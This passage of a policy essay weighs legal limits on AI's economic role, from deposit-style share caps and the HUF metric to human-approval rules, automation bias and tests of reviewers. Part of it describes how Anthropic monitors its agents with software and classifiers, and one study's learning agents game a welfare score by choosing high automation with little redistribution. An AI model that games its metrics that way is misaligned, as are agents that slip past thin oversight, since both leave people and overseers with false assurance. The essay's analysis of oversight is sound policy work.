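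The calculated share of deposits depended on whose deposits counted. Bank of America had recently bought shares in Countrywide, a mortgage lender that owned a savings association. The Federal Reserve left out Countrywide's deposits because the shares did not give Bank of America control. When Bank of America later applied to buy the whole company, it already held about 10.04 per cent of national deposits, according to the Federal Reserve. The cap did not block the purchase because it covered purchases of banks, and a savings association did not legally count as a bank.

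Bank of America used the same gap to buy the investment firm Merrill Lynch, which raised its share of deposits from 10.8 to 11.9 per cent, according to American Banker. The Federal Reserve noted that Merrill's deposits would count toward the cap the next time Bank of America wanted to buy a bank.

### Growth without mergers

A bank that passes 10 per cent by attracting customers breaks no rule. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo were all above the cap by 2014. Tully puts JPMorgan's share at 16.1 per cent at the end of 2022, but he does not explain his method, and the Federal Reserve's method might give a lower figure.

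The closest thing to an official reason for this freedom is in the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Study & Recommendations Regarding Concentration Limits on Large Financial Companies* (2011). The council, a group of federal financial regulators, was examining a second limit, which Congress passed in 2010. It bars mergers that would give one company over 10 per cent of the liabilities of all financial companies, and it also does not restrict internal growth. The council observed that the largest banks had grown mainly by buying others, and argued that such purchases could make them too complicated to manage and supervise.

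Limiting the cap to mergers is also practical, because regulators already have to approve them and can check the bank's share of deposits then. If the cap also covered ordinary growth, a bank at the limit would have to turn savers away, and might have to close accounts because a rival had shrunk.

The cap restricted no bank when Congress passed it. Mergers then brought three banks up to it, and Tully says it essentially stopped them from buying rivals for a decade. They could still buy a failing bank, because the law lets regulators waive the cap in that case. On 1 May 2023 JPMorgan bought nearly all of First Republic, then the second-largest bank ever to fail in the United States. It gained $92 billion in deposits, more than it would have added in 18 months at its average rate from 2014 to 2019.

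JPMorgan Chase (2023) said that competitive bidding had kept down the cost to the deposit insurance fund. Critics objected that the government had helped the largest bank grow larger. *Lawmakers ask how big is too big for US banks* (Kirkel, 2023) reports that Senator JD Vance and many Democrats wanted a tighter rule. A bill from House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2025) would require "clear and convincing evidence" before regulators waive the cap for a failing bank.

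### What a similar cap would miss in AI

The deposit cap's advantage over every limit in the earlier sections is that it stays equally strict as technology improves, because a bank with better software still holds the same fraction of the nation's deposits. A limit on AI's share of a market would likewise not loosen as agents became faster.

A cap that applies only to mergers would miss most displacement. An insurer that replaces 300 claims handlers with agents does not buy another company, and no regulator has to approve the change. A cap on AI would have to cover ordinary growth, which the 1994 law capping bank deposits deliberately avoided.

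The deposit cap also limits each company separately. Ten banks with 10 per cent each could hold every deposit in the country. Under a similar cap on AI, ten companies could each do 10 per cent of all office work, leaving none for people, without any of them exceeding its limit. Lawmakers who wanted to protect workers would need to cap the combined share of all AI systems. The deposit cap has never been meant to protect workers. When people objected in 2007 that Bank of America's purchase would eliminate jobs, the Federal Reserve replied that the law did not allow it to consider this.

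A limit on AI would probably have an equivalent of the failing-bank exception too. If a hospital chain were collapsing and the only bidder relied on AI beyond the legal limit, officials would be under great pressure to approve the sale. The limit would then not hold where people most needed the service.

### Four shares to choose from

A share limit for AI needs a numerator and a denominator, and the proposals use several.

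Labour's share of national income is the part that workers receive as wages, salaries and benefits. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a quarterly version for businesses outside farming. It was about 54 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Other versions are several percentage points higher, partly because statisticians disagree about how to treat the self-employed. A law could set a minimum for labour's share instead of capping AI's share.

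AI's share of output is the value of the goods and services that AI systems produce, divided by the value of all goods and services. No statistical agency appears to publish it. National accounts record what firms sell and what they pay their staff, but not whether a person or an agent did a given piece of work.

The market share of AI-run firms would be the fraction of all sales in a market made by companies that AI systems manage. No official figure exists because company law has no category for AI-run firms. The algorithmic corporation that Arbel and colleagues proposed would create that category. Without it, officials would have to decide how many of a firm's decisions AI must make before the firm counts as AI-run.

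The value of assets held by AI systems is the easiest figure to state, because it is officially zero. Xu (2026) explains in *The Agent Economy* that agents cannot own property, make binding contracts or receive payment directly, so a person or company always holds the bank account or the digital keys. Xu proposes giving agents their own wallets on a blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can join without official permission, so that they could earn money and pay for their own computing power. A regulator might see the balance in such a wallet but have no reliable way to tell whether an agent or a person controlled it.

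Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track AI's share of national output separately from the income of human workers and of capital that people control. The separation matters because a human remains in charge when an owner directs a profitable machine, but may not when an AI system earns and reinvests profits by itself. They also suggest comparing how wealth accumulates in industries that rely heavily on AI and in those that rely on people. Their possible restrictions include limits on AI systems owning assets or taking part in markets, and a progressive tax on AI revenue to fund transfers to people and subsidise human work in important sectors. AI systems already cannot legally own assets, so a ban on AI ownership would currently be redundant.

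### One insurer, six readings

Suppose the insurer and its AI supplier together earn 100 million dollars a year after paying everyone else they buy from, and 60 million of it goes to wages. The 300 claims handlers earn 60,000 dollars each, or 18 million in total. The insurer replaces them with agents that cost 2 million. In one version the owners keep the 16 million they save. In the other, rival insurers do the same and competition passes the whole saving to customers. Ignoring the supplier's own staff, the measures would read as follows:

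| | Before | Owners keep the saving | Customers get the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| People settling claims | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 42% | 50% |
| AI's share of output, valued at what the agents cost | 0% | 2% | 2.4% |
| AI's share of output, valued at the wages they replaced | 0% | 18% | 21% |
| Market share of AI-run firms | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Assets held by AI systems | 0 | 0 | 0 |

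The same 300 people lose their jobs in both versions. A cap on AI-run firms or on assets held by AI would not reflect these job losses, because the insurer still has human directors and shareholders. AI's share of output differs ninefold depending on how officials value the work. In the first version, the share falls as the agents become cheaper, so a firm could reduce its official AI share by negotiating a discount on them.

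Labour's share of income responds most clearly, but it falls by 18 points when the owners keep the money and by only 10 when it goes to customers, so it is a better guide to who receives the income than to how many people lost work.

Labour's share is also an imprecise measure of displacement at national scale. If a million people earning 80,000 dollars each lost their jobs and all their pay became profit, 80 billion dollars would shift from labour to capital, lowering labour's share of a 30 trillion dollar economy by roughly a quarter of a percentage point. Kandasamy cites research in which the US share fell by 4.2 points over about 25 years, which is on average about a quarter of a point every year and a half. Karabarbounis and Neiman, whom he also cites, found declines in most countries since the 1980s, long before AI agents existed. A legal floor under labour's share could therefore take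 effect without any AI displacement, or fail to take effect after a million people lost their jobs.

### A computable measure of displacement

Kandasamy tries to avoid relying on a single share. His Human Utility Factor is a product of three scores:

HUF = A × W × E

A stands for people's agency, W for their wellbeing and E for economic stability. All three depend on quantities a government could influence: how many hours of work a week AI takes over, how much income the state redistributes, and how much employment remains. The formula gives a best level of automation for each country and a minimum level of redistribution, below which no amount of automation improves welfare. Kandasamy says officials could calculate the legal limits from World Bank, OECD and International Monetary Fund statistics.

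He tested the formula in simulations modelled on conditions in the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries. Simulated agents that followed his equations came within 0.2 hours a week of the best level of automation, which mainly confirms that he solved the equations correctly. Agents that learned by trial and error instead settled on high automation with little redistribution, which earned a good score but defeated the purpose of the measure.

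Multiplying scores can allow this. A country that scores 0.6 on all three measures gets 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216. A country with perfect scores for agency and wellbeing but only 0.3 for economic stability gets 0.3, which is higher. A score near zero makes the product very low, but a high score can still make up for a poor one. Kandasamy concludes that a law would need a separate floor for redistribution. A firm or government that had to meet the target would probably look for the same loophole as his simulated agents.

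The choice of scores is also a political judgement. A country that cares more about agency than income could change the equations and get a different limit on automation, and no measurement would show which limit was right.

### A spiral of falling demand

Chen's *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) examines when displacement would lead to further displacement. In its model of the whole economy, a firm gives a task to AI whenever that is cheaper than paying a person. AI becomes more capable and cheaper at steady rates, while adoption starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. With mid-range assumptions, AI could eventually do 60 per cent of tasks and firms would automate 80 per cent of those, or 48 per cent of all tasks.

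Each firm saves money by automating. But workers spend more of their income than owners do, so when many firms replace workers, their customers have less to spend. Firms with disappointing sales then cut costs by automating further. Against this, AI creates new jobs, such as checking its work. Chen writes the change in labour's share over time as

change in labour's share = ρ − d × f − β × π

- ρ is the rate at which new tasks for people appear.
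- d is the fraction of automatable tasks that firms have automated.
- f is the strength of direct replacement by AI.
- π is the shortfall in sales compared with what firms expected.
- β is how strongly firms respond to that shortfall by automating more.

If new tasks appear fast enough, labour's share holds steady or rises. If they appear somewhat too slowly, it settles at a lower level. If AI improves faster than a threshold rate, the loop dominates and labour's share falls towards zero unless the government intervenes.

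Chen calls this a stress test, not a forecast, and the threshold needs caution. As printed, the stability condition in the main text's short proof is easier to meet when firms replace workers more strongly, but Chen concludes the opposite. The loop is plausible without the exact threshold, but a regulator could not derive a legal limit from it.

The model also yields an indicator called Ghost GDP, the growth of output minus the growth of total wages. In the insurer example, the number of claims settled stays the same and wages fall by 30 per cent, so Ghost GDP is 30 percentage points. Unlike AI's share of output, it can be calculated without estimating what agents produced. But it would also rise if profits grew for reasons unrelated to AI.

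### Jobs that nobody advertises

Chen lists three ways for labour's share to fall: layoffs, lower pay (as may have happened to taxi drivers in Wuhan) and hiring freezes. Hiring freezes probably come first and are the hardest to see. If 15 per cent of the insurer's 300 handlers retire or resign each year and the company stops replacing them, 217 remain after two years. After five years 133 remain, and agents have taken over 167 jobs without any layoffs.

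The usual count of AI layoffs would miss all of them. Employers attributed 4,247 job cuts to AI in 2023 and 54,836 in 2025, according to figures Kandasamy cites, and about a quarter of the 60,620 cuts announced in March 2026. These figures rely on employers' own explanations, and some employers may blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway, while others may prefer not to mention it.

A hiring freeze should hurt people looking for their first job, and the best evidence on displacement so far concerns them. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, Stanford economists who study payroll records, published an update whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement". They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. In 2025 they had put the gap at 13 per cent and found that more experienced workers in the same occupations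 had kept their jobs.

This is a relative figure, although Kandasamy describes the earlier one as a 13 per cent decline in employment. If young people's employment grew by 20 per cent in other jobs and fell by 3 per cent in exposed ones, the gap would be 19 per cent, mostly because of the growth in other jobs. The gap alone does not show how many young people are out of work.

AI is not the only possible cause. US interest rates rose steeply from 2022, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. A tax change in 2022 forced companies to spread the cost of developing software over several years instead of deducting it at once. All of this made junior programmers less attractive to employers at about the time ChatGPT appeared.

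In their 2025 paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm, which controls for any shock that affects the whole staff equally. The pattern also held outside computing. This weakens the other explanations but doesn't eliminate them, because a firm short of money may stop hiring junior analysts first. A hiring freeze caused by AI would produce this widening gap. It is hard to think of a share limit that would have reacted to it, because young workers in exposed jobs earn too little of the national income to move labour's share much.

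### More code, few more products

AI's share of output can also overstate displacement. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent. Software releases rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

By the highest figure, there are now 280 units of coding activity for every 100 before AI, and the extra 180 make up 64 per cent of the total. By releases, AI's contribution is 30 out of 130, or 23 per cent, and by downloads it may be close to nothing. If a law capped AI at half of a software company's output, a company with these figures would breach the cap when output was measured by coding activity, but not when it was measured by releases or downloads.

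The gap between activity and releases suggests that writing code was not the main obstacle to releasing software. People still have to decide what to build, test it and take responsibility for it, and those tasks may keep programmers employed even when agents write most of the code. Or releases may take time to catch up. In either case, counting what AI writes would exaggerate how many programmers it has displaced so far.

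### A share limit within one occupation

Share limits work better where people and machines produce the same countable thing, such as taxi trips. An insurance regulator could require every company to report the number of claims settled by people and by agents. If agents could settle at most half, about 150 of the insurer's 300 handlers would keep their jobs, however fast the agents became.

The insurer would then have an incentive to make its remaining handlers faster. If AI drafted every letter and checked every document so that each handler could settle five times as many claims, 30 people could handle the human half. The insurer could even have one person sign a thousand decisions a day, one every 29 seconds, and report them all as human work.

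## Limits on decision authority: firing decisions, boardrooms and an AI laboratory

A limit on AI's share of the work does not ensure that people make the decisions. Lawmakers could instead regulate decision authority directly, but they would need to know who is really deciding. Anthropic has tried to measure this for its own research.

### Who leads the work at Anthropic

Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its own AI does. Anthropic's model, Claude, "led" less than 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August.

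The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL3 as AI doing large parts of a task under close human direction, and AL4, the "leads" level, as AI completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, so roughly two-thirds of it was at AL3, and none reached AL5.

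Anthropic built the index by having its own Claude models rate how much of the work Claude had led, using internal records such as Slack messages. The models may have given Claude too much credit, or missed instructions that a researcher gave aloud and nobody wrote down. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures. They could start by rating a sample of the same records.

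In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Press coverage of the index gives no figure for February, so we can't tell from it whether the number of agents grew in step. If it did, Anthropic was running at most about 1,150 agents in February. That is possible, but the models also improved during those months, and a better model can lead more work without more agents.

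METR spent about 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that help from AI was responsible. Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

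The share of work that AI leads may also be larger than its share of the important decisions. The scale measures how people and AI divided a task, but not how much depended on the result. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the risk in moving from "collaborates" to "leads" as AI making more consequential decisions, such as the direction of research.

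In September, OpenAI reported that over half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. Counting interventions is useful because it records something a person did, but an intervention could be a one-line hint or a completely new plan.

People at Anthropic see very little of what the agents do. Software checks every action before it happens, usually within seconds, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A separate system scans the records afterwards and flags one or two per thousand, or about 100,000 a week. More software reviews those and passes about 50 a week to people, so people see roughly one record in every one to two million.

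### Decisions reserved for people

In 2026 California banned employers from leaving the decision to fire someone to an AI system alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in October 2025. That bill would have required a human reviewer to gather other relevant information whenever an employer relied mainly on software to dismiss or discipline a worker. The state's Labor Commissioner could have enforced it, with a penalty of 500 dollars per violation. That penalty would be a weak deterrent. If a proper review takes two hours of a manager's time at 50 dollars an hour, skipping it saves money unless the chance of being penalised exceeds one in five.

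The ban stops software from firing workers, but a human manager can still dismiss 300 claims handlers and give their work to agents.

The EU has had a broader rule since 2018. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. Exceptions include cases where the person has explicitly consented or a contract makes the automation necessary. In those two cases the person can still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. National data protection authorities can fine a company up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and people can also sue.

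SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that this rule did not cover it because it only calculated scores and lenders made the decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems, including those used for hiring and firing, to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to trust the system too much. The Act separately requires employers to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of turnover, but the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. When they do, Article 14 will still leave it to the overseer to decide whether to overrule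 the system.

The corporate code of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to be natural persons, meaning humans. Arbel and colleagues cite this rule in proposing companies run by AI. No inspector checks compliance, but shareholders can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to decide whether a director validly holds office.

The rule gives humans formal control of the company but sets no minimum for how much they must use it. A board may have a single member, and directors may rely in good faith on reports from officers and outside experts. A lone director could therefore adopt whatever strategy the company's agents drafted and an officer forwarded. Directors may also not know what their agents are doing. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) believe that staff in most organisations now use agents without approval, often without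 the directors' knowledge, but the paper gives no figures.

### When approval is empty

All four rules depend on a person who actually exercises judgement. Uber cut several drivers off from its app after its software flagged signs of fraud. The drivers argued in court that a machine had in effect dismissed them, while Uber said its staff had reviewed each case. A lower court in Amsterdam accepted Uber's account in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the staff's role in the decisions was little more than symbolic. Uber hadn't shown what qualifications the reviewers had or what they knew, and the drivers had had no chance to give their side. Article 22 therefore applied, and the drivers were entitled to an explanation of how the system worked.

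The ruling shows that a court can examine whether the person who signed a decision actually reviewed it, but it came two and a half years after the drivers sued. An inspector looking for approvals given without real review across a whole industry would need a faster test than a lawsuit.

Even conscientious reviewers often accept wrong suggestions from an AI system. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans for signs of cancer. Each scan came with a suggested rating, sometimes deliberately wrong, that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from about 82 to 46 per cent. These were specialists doing the job they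 had trained for, so a loan officer with a queue of files is unlikely to do better.

Reviewing also gets harder as AI improves. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools among other objects, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed about 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. A person checking an AI system that is nearly always right probably also misses a larger share of its errors. A rule requiring human approval may therefore weaken as AI improves, as number caps do, although for a different reason.

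In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect. He worried that the policies therefore help governments justify using faulty software.

Some companies have stopped asking people for routine approvals. The Daily AI Digest's *D.A.D. Week In Review* (2026) reports that from 14 August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for many subscribers to Claude Code, its programming agent, so that a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) approves most actions instead of the user. This may well be safer than relying on a user who clicks "yes" without reading, but it also means that one piece of software approves the actions of another.

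### Ceilings on agency

Regulators could try to limit the agent itself instead of relying on the person who checks it. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring an agent's agency separately from its intelligence. They score agency on preference rigidity (how firmly the agent keeps the same preferences from task to task), independent operation (how far it proceeds without asking a person) and goal persistence (how hard it tries to get around obstacles).

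The scores would come from inside the model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it works. Researchers can train a probe, a simple statistical test, to find the direction in those numbers that corresponds to a trait. Pushing the numbers along that direction strengthens or weakens the trait:

h′ = h + α × v

- h is the model's internal state at one layer, and h′ is the state after the change.
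- v is the direction that the probe found.
- α is the strength of the push, scaled so that 1 moves the probe's reading by one standard deviation.

A controller would adjust α until the reading reached a target between −1 and 1. Earlier researchers used this method to read and change a model's internal estimate of a user's age, gender, education and social status. Boddy and Joseph expect it to work for agency too, but have not tested it.

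If it does work, regulators could set a low limit on independent operation for agents in power stations and a higher one for research assistants. Insurers could charge more for agents with high scores, and no developer could release an agent above an overall ceiling. Inspectors would need access to the model's internal workings. That is feasible when a developer runs the model on its own computers, but anyone who downloads an open model could raise its independence again.

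The ceiling has a more basic weakness as a guard against displacement, because a program can have authority without agency. A credit-scoring program has no goals and never works around an obstacle, but if a bank lends to everyone above 700 points and nobody below, the program decides who gets a loan. An agent with a low score for independent operation would stop and ask a person more often, which helps only if that person thinks before answering. The ceiling would do more to prevent incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents' persistence was part of the danger.

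### Mandates that machines enforce

Blycha and colleagues propose a system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, that would limit what each agent may do. An official register would link every agent to a legally responsible person. Each agent would carry a digital legal document setting out its authority, and software would check that document and the current law before the agent acted. The responsible person could withdraw the authority at any time.

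For example, a hospital might let a purchasing agent spend up to 5,000 dollars per order and 50,000 dollars a month with approved suppliers. If the agent tried to place an order for 6,000 dollars, the software would block it and refer it to a manager. The agent could split the order into two of 3,000 dollars, but both would count towards the monthly limit.

A spending limit for each agent is one of the few designs in which the number of agents matters a great deal. If each agent may spend 50,000 dollars a month, one agent can spend at most 50,000 and twenty can spend a million, however capable they are. Capping the number of agents would therefore cap their total spending authority. But the hospital could do this more simply by giving all its purchasing agents one shared budget, and then their number wouldn't matter.

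Machines can check a spending limit exactly, but a clause that requires a "reasonable" price or a "fair" dismissal is much harder to check. The design relies on software to interpret such clauses, so another machine makes that judgement. Blycha and colleagues say that agents outside the system are one of its limits and that it still needs testing in practice. They suggest that businesses deal only with registered agents, which would give owners a strong reason to register.

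### Five per cent of the decisions, 60 per cent of the money

A government could also cap AI's share of all decisions, as some would cap its share of output. The result would depend on whether officials counted all decisions equally or gave more weight to important ones.

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 business loan applications a year. Its AI agents decide the 500 largest, because those files run to hundreds of pages and the agents read faster than the loan officers, who decide the rest.

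| | Loans decided | Average size | Money at stake | Share of decisions | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents | 500 | $1.14 million | $570 million | 5% | 60% |
| Loan officers | 9,500 | $40,000 | $380 million | 95% | 40% |

If the law lets AI make at most 10 per cent of decisions, the bank complies easily, although its agents control most of the money. It could lower the agents' share of decisions further by having its officers approve every small loan in four stages. That would raise the number of human decisions to 38,000 and cut the agents' share to 1.3 per cent without changing who gets a loan. Counting the agents would not reveal the problem either, because a single agent could handle 500 loans a year, or about two per working day.

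Weighing decisions by money would catch this bank. The Center for AI Policy has proposed a rule of this kind, which would require a qualified professional, such as a doctor or a compliance officer, to approve any action that could endanger life, move large sums or alter critical infrastructure. But the bank could respond by having people decide the 500 large loans and agents the 9,500 small ones, leaving AI with 95 per cent of decisions and 40 per cent of the money. If a large loan takes an officer 20 hours and a small one takes four, the bank would need about five officers for the large loans and would have replaced about 19 who used to handle the small ones, even though people would still control most of the money.

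Money is also a poor measure of what a decision means to the people it affects. A loan of 40,000 dollars may determine whether a family keeps its shop, while a large company refused a million dollars may go to another bank. Officials could limit both the number of decisions and the money involved. This would prevent the bank from swapping one kind of loan for the other, but officials would still have to define what counts as one decision.

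Australia's Robodebt scheme, which Blycha and colleagues cite as a case of automated decisions causing harm at scale, shows why this matters. The government used software to estimate welfare recipients' earnings by averaging their annual income over the year, and it demanded repayment from hundreds of thousands of people. One could count those demands as hundreds of thousands of decisions by a machine or as one decision by the officials who chose the formula. At the bank, by contrast, if an agent chose the minimum credit score, loan officers might sign all 10,000 decisions even though the agent had settled most of them in advance.

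This problem will grow if agents take on higher-level tasks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Anthropic itself warns that a single decision could have larger consequences as automation increases. Among a billion decisions a month inside one company, nearly all of them trivial, the few that matter would be hard to find.

### Testing the reviewers

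Supporters of human approval can reply that empty approval can be measured. The simplest measure is how often people overrule the AI. A reviewer who never disagrees in 10,000 cases is probably not reviewing them. But the rate alone is easy to fake, and a low rate may only mean that the AI is usually right.

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. One reviewer reads the files carefully and another rejects every twentieth recommendation without looking:

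| | Recommendations overruled | Errors caught | Correct recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Every twentieth | 50 | about 2 or 3 | about 47 or 48 |

Both reviewers overrule the system 5 per cent of the time, but the careful one catches 80 per cent of the errors and the other catches about 5 per cent. A regulator who knew only the overruling rate could not tell them apart, and a legal minimum rate would give companies a reason to employ the second kind.

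Airports use a better method. Their screening machines sometimes add the image of a fictional weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and record whether the officer notices it. An inspector could do the same at the bank by slipping 20 deliberately wrong recommendations a month into the queue and requiring the reviewers to catch at least 15. Seeing errors more often should also keep reviewers more alert. The bank would have to intercept the planted errors before they reached an applicant, and the inspector would have to make them hard to tell from real ones.

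Reviewers also need time and the power to disagree. If a manager disciplines staff who slow down the queue, a reviewer may notice an error and approve the decision anyway. Inspectors could compare the time each reviewer spends per file with the time an unhurried expert takes, and check what happened to staff who often overruled the system.

### What waiting for people costs

Reviewing decisions properly takes time. If Anthropic's staff had spent ten seconds approving each of the billion decisions its agents made in August, the company would have needed about 16,500 people working on it full time. Ten seconds is too short to understand most of those decisions.

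Slow review matters more as the rest of the work speeds up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that checking code written by Claude has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic. It connects this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. Suppose a change to a program takes ten hours to write and two hours to review. If AI writes it 20 times as fast, the whole job takes two and a half hours instead of 12. Dropping the review would then save four-fifths of the time, compared with a sixth before AI.

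Competition will push firms to drop human review, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. A legal requirement would remove the pressure from competitors under the same law, but not from those abroad. It would also make patients wait longer for results, and where the AI is more accurate than the reviewer, some corrections would make decisions worse.

A law could reduce the burden by letting agents act first when a mistake would be easy to undo, such as a wrong letter or a refundable payment, and making them wait otherwise. Someone would have to decide which actions belong in each group, and firms would argue that nearly everything can be undone.

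The right to ask for a human review, as in Article 22, takes even less staff time because only people who object use it. If 3 per cent of the bank's 10,000 applicants asked for a review and each review took two hours, the bank would need 600 hours a year, less than a third of one officer's time. But applicants who do not realise that software refused them have no reason to ask.
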